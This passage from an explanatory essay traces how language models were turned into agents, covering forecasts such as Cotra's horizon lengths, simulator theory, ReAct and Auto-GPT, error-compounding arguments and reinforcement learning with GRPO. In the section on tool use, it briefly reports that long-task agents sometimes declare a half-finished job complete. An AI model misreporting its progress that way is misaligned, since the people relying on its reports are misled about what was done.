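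His main example of how a system can have broad knowledge without broad aims was translation. A translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If engineers optimise it for quality and efficiency, planning beyond that task does not help.

Drexler still expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he treated task-focused agents as one kind of service. He also expected competition to push tactical decisions, where speed matters, towards AI. He did not expect the same of strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice.

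He was right that broad, useful services would precede general agents. But he expected broad abilities to come mostly from combining specialised systems, and a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. This weakens his case against all-purpose agents, because much of the range they needed was already in one network, and building one no longer depended on a large engineering project to connect a separate system for every service.

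*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post, argues that it is worrying for language models to plan well before agents are built. Any agent built later could immediately use the planning ability of models that seem harmless because they don't act. The post therefore considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planners, the reverse of most proposals to keep AI non-agentic.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

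Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified the difficulty of long tasks in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

For most of the forecast, Cotra assumed that the model would need about as much processing power as a human brain. The cost of training it then depends on three quantities:

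training compute = operations per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. Epoch AI's summary of the draft, *Grokking Bioanchors*, gives the example of a true-or-false question about a sentence, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. For an agent running a business, it could be months.

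Suppose a model performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ data points. If it gets useful feedback every subjective second, training takes 10³⁰ operations. If it learns only after an hour-long task whether it did well, each data point takes 3,600 subjective seconds, so training takes 3,600 times as many operations, or 3.6 × 10³³.

Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative model would need, so she used three cases:

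| Case | Effective horizon, in subjective seconds | Equivalent for a person | Central estimate of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² operations |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ operations |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ operations |

She gave the three cases a combined weight of 65%, including 30% for the medium one. Most of the rest went to other comparisons with biology, such as the computation performed by all nervous systems during evolution. Her overall median was 2050. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10²³ operations, far fewer than even the short case required.

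The model implies that tasks with quick feedback should come first, but the delay before other tasks follow depends on how fast computing grows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective compute, which counts both additional computing and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. At that rate, the 3,600-fold increase in the example takes about three and a half years instead of more than six. With the faster growth, a closely related model puts human-level AI around 2030.

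Astral Codex Ten also compares Cotra's horizons with METR's later measurements of the length of tasks agents can finish, and concludes that AI has already passed the short case. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon concerns how long a model in training has to wait for useful feedback. An agent could complete a day's work after training mostly on shorter tasks.

The formula also applies one horizon to all the training, but laboratories later trained agents in stages. Suppose a model trains mostly on predicting text, with a horizon of one subjective second, and then learns from one hour-long task for every million of those data points. The long tasks add only 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.36%, to the training compute. The ratio of tasks to data points can be even lower in practice. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had about 2.8 million tokens of pre-training for each attempt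 it later made at a problem. Learning from long tasks still takes a lot of compute because feedback is slow, but it takes far less when a model has already learned most of what it needs through prediction.

### Forecasts by year and by length of task

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario starting in 2022. It was unusual in explaining in detail how predictors would become agents.

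| Year | Kokotajlo's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Large models of text and images replace GPT-3, and chatbots are fun but erratic | ChatGPT appeared in November, though it handled only text |
| 2023 | Excitement becomes extreme, and people expect AI assistants soon | Broadly correct |
| 2024 | Developers stop training much larger models, and the excitement fades | Wrong: ChatGPT's weekly users had tripled in about a year by December |
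| 2025 | Reinforcement learning turns a pre-trained model into an expert player of Diplomacy, a game of negotiation | Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| 2026 | The same methods produce the first real AI assistants | Meta and OpenAI released personal agents, though coding agents were already common |

The scenario's most impressive forecast was the order of development. Kokotajlo expected developers to pre-train a model on a huge body of data, build it into a larger system, and then use reinforcement learning to make it an agent. He described the assistants of 2026 as combining the knowledge of pre-trained models with the agency of game-playing systems. He was less accurate about the training tasks. He expected developers to train these models on more and more games, but they relied much more on mathematics and computer code.

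Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale for forecasting AI capabilities in *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task.

| Time | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in a picture, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short passage, looking up facts |
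| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, running errands online |
| 1 day | Developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a start-up, supervising a large project |

Ngo thought the systems of early 2023 had reached the one-second level, were close to the one-minute level, and were a couple of years from the one-hour level. The scale combines generative and decision-making tasks, because an hour's work may mean writing an article or making a series of purchases. But longer tasks usually require more decisions that depend on earlier results, so progress along the scale increasingly means progress in agency.

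He also expected that by the end of 2025, AI would write effective plans better than any individual human in many fields, but the best humans would still be better at reliably pursuing a plan over several days. The second forecast held up, since the tasks METR's agents could finish half the time were still only hours long.

### Predicting people who have goals

Karnofsky and his critics had mostly discussed systems that search for the best action. Language models instead predict what a person would write next. Two works from 2022 explained how these models could behave like agents without being designed as agents.

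The first, *Simulators*, was an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. Human text records people arguing, planning and pursuing all kinds of goals, so a model that predicts it well has to capture how those goals affect what people write. But training scores only predictive accuracy, so it does not reward the model for favouring stories in which the detective solves the case over those in which the thief escapes. It also does not reward the model for steering a passage towards something easier to predict, because the rest of a training document is already fixed.

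janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine what happens next and have no aims, yet creatures with aims exist in the world they govern. In the same way, janus distinguished the simulator, which is the model, from the characters it simulates. A sufficiently good predictor could imitate agents with any goal and with any level of skill up to its own limits.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made a related argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He described a toy collection of documents whose authors hold incompatible beliefs. A model trained on all of them has no consistent set of beliefs, but after reading the start of a document it can infer what kind of author wrote it and continue accordingly. In probability terms, the model averages over the possible authors:

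p(next words | text) = sum over authors of p(author | text) × p(next words | author, text)

Suppose half the authors are careful travellers, who check the baggage rules before booking 90% of the time, and half are careless ones, who do so 10% of the time. With no text to go on, a perfect predictor assigns a 50% probability to an author checking the rules. The text then shows that the author looked up a passport's expiry date, which 80% of careful travellers and 20% of careless ones do. The author is now 80% likely to be careful, so the probability of checking the baggage rules rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If the author had not looked up the date, it would have fallen to 26%.

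This calculation shows why a good prompt can make a model act more competently, and why pure imitation is risky over many steps. If the model makes a careless mistake, its text looks more like the work of a careless author, so further mistakes become more likely. Training on rewards can correct this because it favours actions that succeed over actions that fit the text.

Andreas reviewed evidence that models represent the beliefs and goals of the writers they imitate, though unreliably. This supports the idea that they can be building blocks for agents. janus's account applies best to models trained only on prediction, because later training on rewards can make one kind of behaviour much more likely than the rest. A model with no goal of its own can still cause harm once someone connects it to tools. For example, if it imitates a travel agent and a program sends its commands to an airline,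 the airline issues real tickets.

Gwern once thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical, but changed that view after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Language models fit neither side of the 2012 debate very well. They learned without pursuing goals in the world, as Karnofsky's supporters might have hoped, but they also learned to behave like people who pursue goals.

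### General agents contain world models

Researchers have also disagreed about whether agents need to predict. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model of the world, because an agent can keep checking the world itself. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents do need such a model.

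Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for the outcomes of each action. The agent sees the whole situation. It receives goals of up to n steps, including choices between alternative goals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its allowed rate of failure.

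The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an airline approves a certain request with unknown probability P. The agent has to make the request 100 times, and before it starts, it chooses whether to aim for at most k approvals or more than k. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards, P must be about 30%. Repeating this for every action and situation produces a complete world model without looking inside the agent.

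The error in each estimated probability is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When the true probability P is 0.5 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1), the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001 steps. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals each probability to within about 0.07 if it maintains that rate on goals of 1,001 steps. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it performs perfectly.

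They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

Real agents rarely observe their whole environment, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to both cases. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. This makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a result about toy problems, though neither the original proof nor the extension covers environments whose rules change over time.

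The theorem implies that any agent able to handle varied, long goals must have learned how its environment responds, so training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that environment. It also helps explain why prediction is useful preparation for agency, since a system with an accurate model can in principle plan for any well-defined goal without further practice.

But the theorem only describes what a finished agent contains. The agent could have learned its world model and its policy together through trial and error. The agents in the experiment learned from records of random actions and saw no text. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks could cause a world model to emerge, in which case learning to act would produce the ability to predict.

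The theorem also requires a specific kind of prediction, the probability of each next situation given the agent's own action. A language model predicts text that other people wrote, which may describe the consequences of cancelling a flight but doesn't record how one particular website will respond. Generative pre-training can therefore supply much of the knowledge a general agent needs, but not all of it, and other sources could supply that knowledge too. The case for doing it first is that the text already exists and is cheap to obtain.

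Developers can also train a model to both predict and act. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that jointly predict future observations and actions, and notes that these models and video generators have made the distinction between predicting the world and acting in it less clear.

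## 2021–2024: first attempts to make language models act

From 2021, researchers tried two ways of turning generative models into agents. Some trained networks built like language models to predict the actions in recordings of games and robots. Others connected existing language models to tools. Both approaches produced impressive demonstrations, but no agent that people could rely on for long, unfamiliar tasks.

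### Predicting actions from recordings

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. They wrote each recording of an agent's behaviour as a sequence:

return still to come, situation, action, return still to come, situation, action, …

The return still to come is the total reward the recorded agent went on to collect. The network learned to predict each action from everything before it. To use it, the researchers asked for a high return. If they asked for 100 points and the first few actions earned 10, they then asked for the remaining 90.

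This could produce better behaviour than the recordings contained. In a toy example, the recordings were random walks around a network of points, and asking for the highest return produced the shortest route. The Atari tests used 500,000 steps of stored play by a DQN agent, with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional player is 100. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 268, compared with 211 for CQL, a leading conventional algorithm for learning from recordings. On Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored 15 and CQL scored 104.

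Much of this success came from imitating the best recordings. Chen and colleagues found that, on simulated running and walking tasks, a network that copied only the best 10% of the recordings often did about as well.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names trajectory stitching as the method's central limitation. Suppose one recorded traveller books a cheap flight and a bad hotel, while another books an expensive flight and a good hotel. The best trip combines the cheap flight with the good hotel, but no recording has a return that high, so the network has no example of how to achieve it. Q-learning can combine the two recordings because it values each situation by the best return that can follow from it.

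DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), applied prediction to a much wider range of tasks. A single network with 1.2 billion parameters captioned images, held conversations, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted all the data, including button presses and joint movements, into tokens and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random performance to an expert's score.

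Gato used a single network for many tasks, a gain in breadth over AlphaZero, which had needed a separate network for each game. But Gato learned its skills by copying. About 85% of its training sequences recorded control tasks, mostly performed by specialist agents that had learned them through reinforcement learning. Those specialists still outperformed Gato on Atari.

Gato could also take in only 1,024 tokens at a time. Recordings of the real robot arm used about 156 tokens per step, at 20 steps a second, so 1,024 tokens covered about a third of a second. An added memory extended this span somewhat when Gato was in use.

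### Connecting language models to tools

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could act without further training. The model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, received one to six worked examples in its prompt. Besides ordinary actions, it could write "thoughts", which changed nothing in the environment but stayed in the text it used to choose its next action. To find a pepper shaker in a simulated kitchen, for example, it could list the likely places, go to a cabinet, read what was there and revise its plan.

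They tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Test | Thoughts and actions | Actions only | Agents trained for the task | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71% | 45% | 37% | not reported |
| WebShop | 40% | 30% | 29% | 60% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several attempts, and ReAct averaged 57% across six prompts. Even so, a model with two examples in its prompt beat an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. This is good evidence for Karpathy's view that representations have to come first, because PaLM had already learned facts such as where people keep pepper.

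Yao and colleagues also read a sample of ReAct's failed attempts to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In 47% of them, the model made reasoning errors, often repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. Another 23% failed after a search returned nothing useful.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's improvement to prompt examples that closely resembled the task, not to alternating thoughts with actions. It reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. If this explanation is right, the prompt mainly showed the model what a solution looked like, and an agent without a matching example should do much worse.

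Auto-GPT worked without such examples. The developer Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, the same month as GPT-4, and it quickly became popular. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to divide the goal into smaller tasks, use tools such as a web browser, and decide what to do next.

*GAIA* (2023) tested Auto-GPT on questions that require browsing, reasoning and other tools, at three levels of difficulty. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) gives the scores by level:

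| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 15% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Auto-GPT did slightly better than GPT-4 alone on the easiest questions (level 1) and slightly worse on level 2. When a person chose the tools, GPT-4 scored twice as high as Auto-GPT on level 1, so Auto-GPT's poor choice of tools lowered its score considerably. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, improved similar agents by giving them suggestions from models trained to imitate people on the task.

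The basic design was not the main problem. By 2025, newer language models running in loops answered up to 65% of GAIA's public questions, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The scores in the table are for GAIA's private questions, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the different questions.

### How one mistake leads to others

Roboticists had explained a weakness of imitation long before these systems existed. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. If a bad step costs at most 1, the policy's extra cost over T steps can be as high as

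ε · T²

Over T steps, the policy has T chances to go wrong, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. After a mistake, the policy may be in a situation the expert never encountered, so the training data has no example of what to do. With an error rate ε of 0.1% per step and T at 100, the bound on the expected number of bad steps is 10. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected number would be 0.1. The bound comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, who also constructed a problem that reaches it.

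A booking agent that learns from recordings of experts who made no mistakes has this problem, because it never sees anyone buy a ticket for the wrong day and then cancel it.

Ross and colleagues proposed a corrective form of training called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
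4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The extra cost then grows only as

u · ε · T

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows in proportion to T. If the mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. An agent can therefore learn to recover from opening the wrong web page, but no training will get back the price of a non-refundable ticket.

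DAgger needs an expert to label every new situation, which would be expensive for office work. Reinforcement learning also trains the model in situations its own actions create, but it uses rewards instead of an expert's answers. From 2024, developers increasingly used it to train language models on reasoning and multi-step tasks.

The ε · T² bound describes the worst case. Language models have an advantage over a robot that has seen only perfect demonstrations, because their training text includes people making mistakes and correcting them. But that text contains few step-by-step records of someone recovering from an error on an airline's website.

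### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A model can go wrong even if it has learned its training data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The training data records an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on this data correctly learns that whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

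Now the model has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 half the time, as the expert did, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is 50%. The expert's choice depended on the prize's location, but the model's did not, so the model's choice is not evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model sees afterwards. When the model watches an expert, its belief about θ should be proportional to

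P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the model itself chose the action, the middle term should disappear:

P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The model should learn from the effects of its actions without treating the actions as evidence about the world. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't distinguish between the two, because the model's own words enter the context in the same form as everyone else's.

Suppose airline staff in the training data write "your refund is approved" only after checking the fare rules on another screen. A model without access to that screen may write the same sentence, then continue as though the fare were refundable. Asking a Decision Transformer for a high total reward can cause a similar error. If high rewards in the training data depended partly on hidden luck, the network acts as though the same luck will recur.

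The problem is much smaller when the model can see what the expert saw, so a tool that displays the fare rules would help. Ortega and colleagues also showed that training can teach a model to treat its own actions correctly. Self-delusion is therefore a reason not to rely on imitation alone, but it doesn't rule out building agents from language models.

### What 99% reliability means

Even an agent that chooses well at almost every step can be poor at long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing T steps is pᵀ. The number of steps that the agent can finish with probability s is

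H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length finished half the time | Length finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. Agents can therefore seem useless for years while their models steadily improve, and then suddenly become useful. The last column shows why an impressive demonstration may not lead to a dependable product. An agent that finishes 693-step tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of 10 steps or fewer.

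This arithmetic probably explains part of Auto-GPT's failure, but the GAIA scores can't show how much, because the harder questions generally needed both more steps and more difficult reasoning.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

LeCun, who was then at Meta, used the same arithmetic to argue that language models were a dead end. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also argued that such models could not plan, and proposed systems that would use a learned world model to search for good sequences of actions.

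The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes errors are equally likely at every position, independent of each other and impossible to repair. LeCun acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that independence was "a very strong assumption". Under these assumptions, with an error rate of 1% per token, about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 would be correct. Language models did far better than that in 2024, so either their error rates were much lower or the assumptions were wrong.

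For agents, the assumption about repair matters most. A coding agent can run a test, read the error message and fix the fault. Miranda suggests modelling such an agent as a system that moves between being on track and off track. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step when on track, and a 20% chance of recovering at each step when off track. In the long run, it is on track about 95% of the time (0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20)). Without recovery, it would have only a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps.

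*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also notes that models routinely correct themselves, and argues that most of the risk of error comes from a few "key" tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the rest have a 0.001% error rate. The whole answer is correct 81% of the time. Spreading the same expected number of errors evenly over all the tokens would give the same result, so concentrating them doesn't help by itself. The argument works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer.

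Error accumulation is also weak evidence about whether a model can plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that accumulated errors can stop a model from carrying out a plan, which is different from being unable to make one. LeCun's separate argument about planning was that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is. But a model can spend more on a hard question by writing more reasoning before it answers.

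*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a planning problem. Its agents answered questions by moving step by step through a network of facts in which a correct path always existed. Agents that chose whichever next step looked best often went wrong early and rarely recovered. Those that first simulated a few steps ahead made fewer early mistakes and recovered more often. This limits the reply to LeCun, since an agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. But most of the tests used a small model from 2024, and a stronger model may consider later consequences in its written reasoning.

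### Testing long execution directly

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge and no choice about what to do next.

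Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take about 69 turns to reach that halfway point. Accuracy fell as the task went on, so these models did worse than a formula that assumes a constant error rate would predict.

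To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. This follows from Andreas's example of careful and careless travellers, because a predictor given careless work assigns a higher probability to more of it. Very large models remained almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct record, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained wrong answers.

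Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may lead a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that removing the models' earlier reasoning from the record may have let them process each turn afresh.

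Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add even four numbers this way, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. The team then measured the longest sum that leading models could complete at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Success per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
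| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column applies the independent-error formula to the results. GPT-5's implied accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times longer. Adding numbers is much simpler than booking a trip, where actions have side effects and there may be several good plans. Still, within 18 months of LeCun's lecture, a language model was completing more than 2,000 steps in a row, although his formula had seemed to set a low limit on the length of such work.

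## 2024–2026: training language models to act by reinforcement

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a similar model, R1, in January 2025. Developers then used much the same method to train models that run code, search the web and use other tools. These systems merged the two families, because pre-training supplies a fairly good policy and reinforcement learning then improves it.

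The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program computes each reward by checking the result, for example by comparing an answer with the correct one or running tests on code.

### One training step

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek explains how it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The engineers began with a pre-trained model and gave it no examples of worked reasoning. Each training step had five parts:

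1. The program picked 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. It drew its tokens at random from its predicted probabilities, so the attempts differed.
3. A checker rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for following the required format.
4. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
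5. An update made the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of worse-than-average attempts less probable.

The comparison gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ignoring the format reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

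| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect on the model. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that question.

This algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a simpler variant of PPO, which OpenAI used for its Dota agent. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how well the policy should do, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. It keeps PPO's limit on each round of updates and adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

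R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average competitor's. Its responses became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and the format.

The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek then trained R1 on about 800,000 more examples, including the best of the model's own answers, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of requests.

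### Why this worked after pre-training

GRPO needs at least one success in a group before it can learn from a question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains a success with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At R1-Zero's initial AIME average of 15.6%, this comes to 93%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so some groups would contain many successes and others none, but the model would have plenty to learn from. An agent clicking at random through the ten-step web task described earlier would succeed at least once in about one group in 640 billion.

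*Primitives and Paths* (2026) used synthetic tasks to test this dependence. Reinforcement learning improved only the versions of a model that could already produce some complete solutions. Mastering the individual steps was not enough. When the researchers also taught a model to combine steps, it began to find complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved it a great deal.

### From answering questions to using tools

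To train an agent, engineers replace the question with an environment. A software environment might contain a program with a bug. The model reads and edits files and runs commands, and the environment returns the output of each command. When the model stops, hidden tests determine the reward. A browser environment might contain a copy of an online shop and a script that checks whether the model ordered the right product.

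The update works the same way as for R1-Zero, but a single reward now covers many more decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this as a harder credit assignment problem and cites experiments in which agents with only occasional feedback fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists other failures common on tasks that take hours, such as forgetting an earlier decision or declaring a half-finished job complete.

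Developers often train agents for long tasks gradually. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for tasks too long to fit in a model's context, the text it can take in at once. The team first trained the model to imitate pieces cut from long recordings of such work, then used reinforcement learning with a time limit that they raised in stages. KLong substantially outperformed strong competitors on very long tasks and improved at other coding work.

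### When only the number of steps changes

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell how much length matters by itself. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks that needed the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. According to labindex's *horizon length*, they also used a sliding-block puzzle and the simulated shop WebShop, and their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

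Length alone was enough to make training unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026) describes how models improved steadily on the shorter puzzles, while training on the longer ones collapsed. A simple calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a model starts with an 80% chance of getting each move right, and any mistake ruins the puzzle:

| Moves needed | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
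|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 84% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.2% |

The model is equally good at each move in all three cases, but at 40 moves every attempt fails in almost every group, and the model learns nothing from those groups. When a failed attempt gets a negative advantage, the update also makes its correct moves less probable, because all its moves share that advantage.

Kim and colleagues found two ways to make training more stable. One let the model make several moves in a single action, such as filling three cells at once. The other divided the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block, each with its own reward. According to WisPaper, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could then solve puzzles with 45, but not puzzles that required a new method of deduction.

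Another remedy is to start with short tasks and lengthen them. *h1* (2025) trains models on increasingly long chains of simple problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. It proves that, in a simplified model of learning, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts on full-length chains. Lengthening the chains gradually avoids this exponential growth and works as well as rewarding every step.

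However, skill at short tasks does not always carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model of the same size learned four-step tasks perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. The result does not contradict the Sudoku experiments, because this model learned by imitation and its longer tasks also required it to keep track of more material. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent trained on hour-long jobs could do week-long ones.

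Agents may also fail to learn to combine actions without guidance. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) allowed agents to take several actions at a time in the household game ALFWorld. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO soon went back to single actions. With extra guidance on which actions belong together, agents took three or four at a time and succeeded more often.

Training on longer examples can even make agents perform worse. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents that learned command-line work from recordings of different lengths. Those trained on the longest recordings were the most persistent at recovering from errors, but they often kept working after they solved an easy task, and sometimes broke a correct solution. On one text-editing task, doubling the length of the recordings reduced successes from five to three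 out of eight attempts and increased the average run from 13 rounds to 23.

### How rewards help with planning, and what they cost

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied planning as route-finding. They trained a very small language model to write routes between places in a random network of 100 places. The model first imitated ten random routes for each of about 20% of the possible pairs of places. They then tested it on the other pairs.

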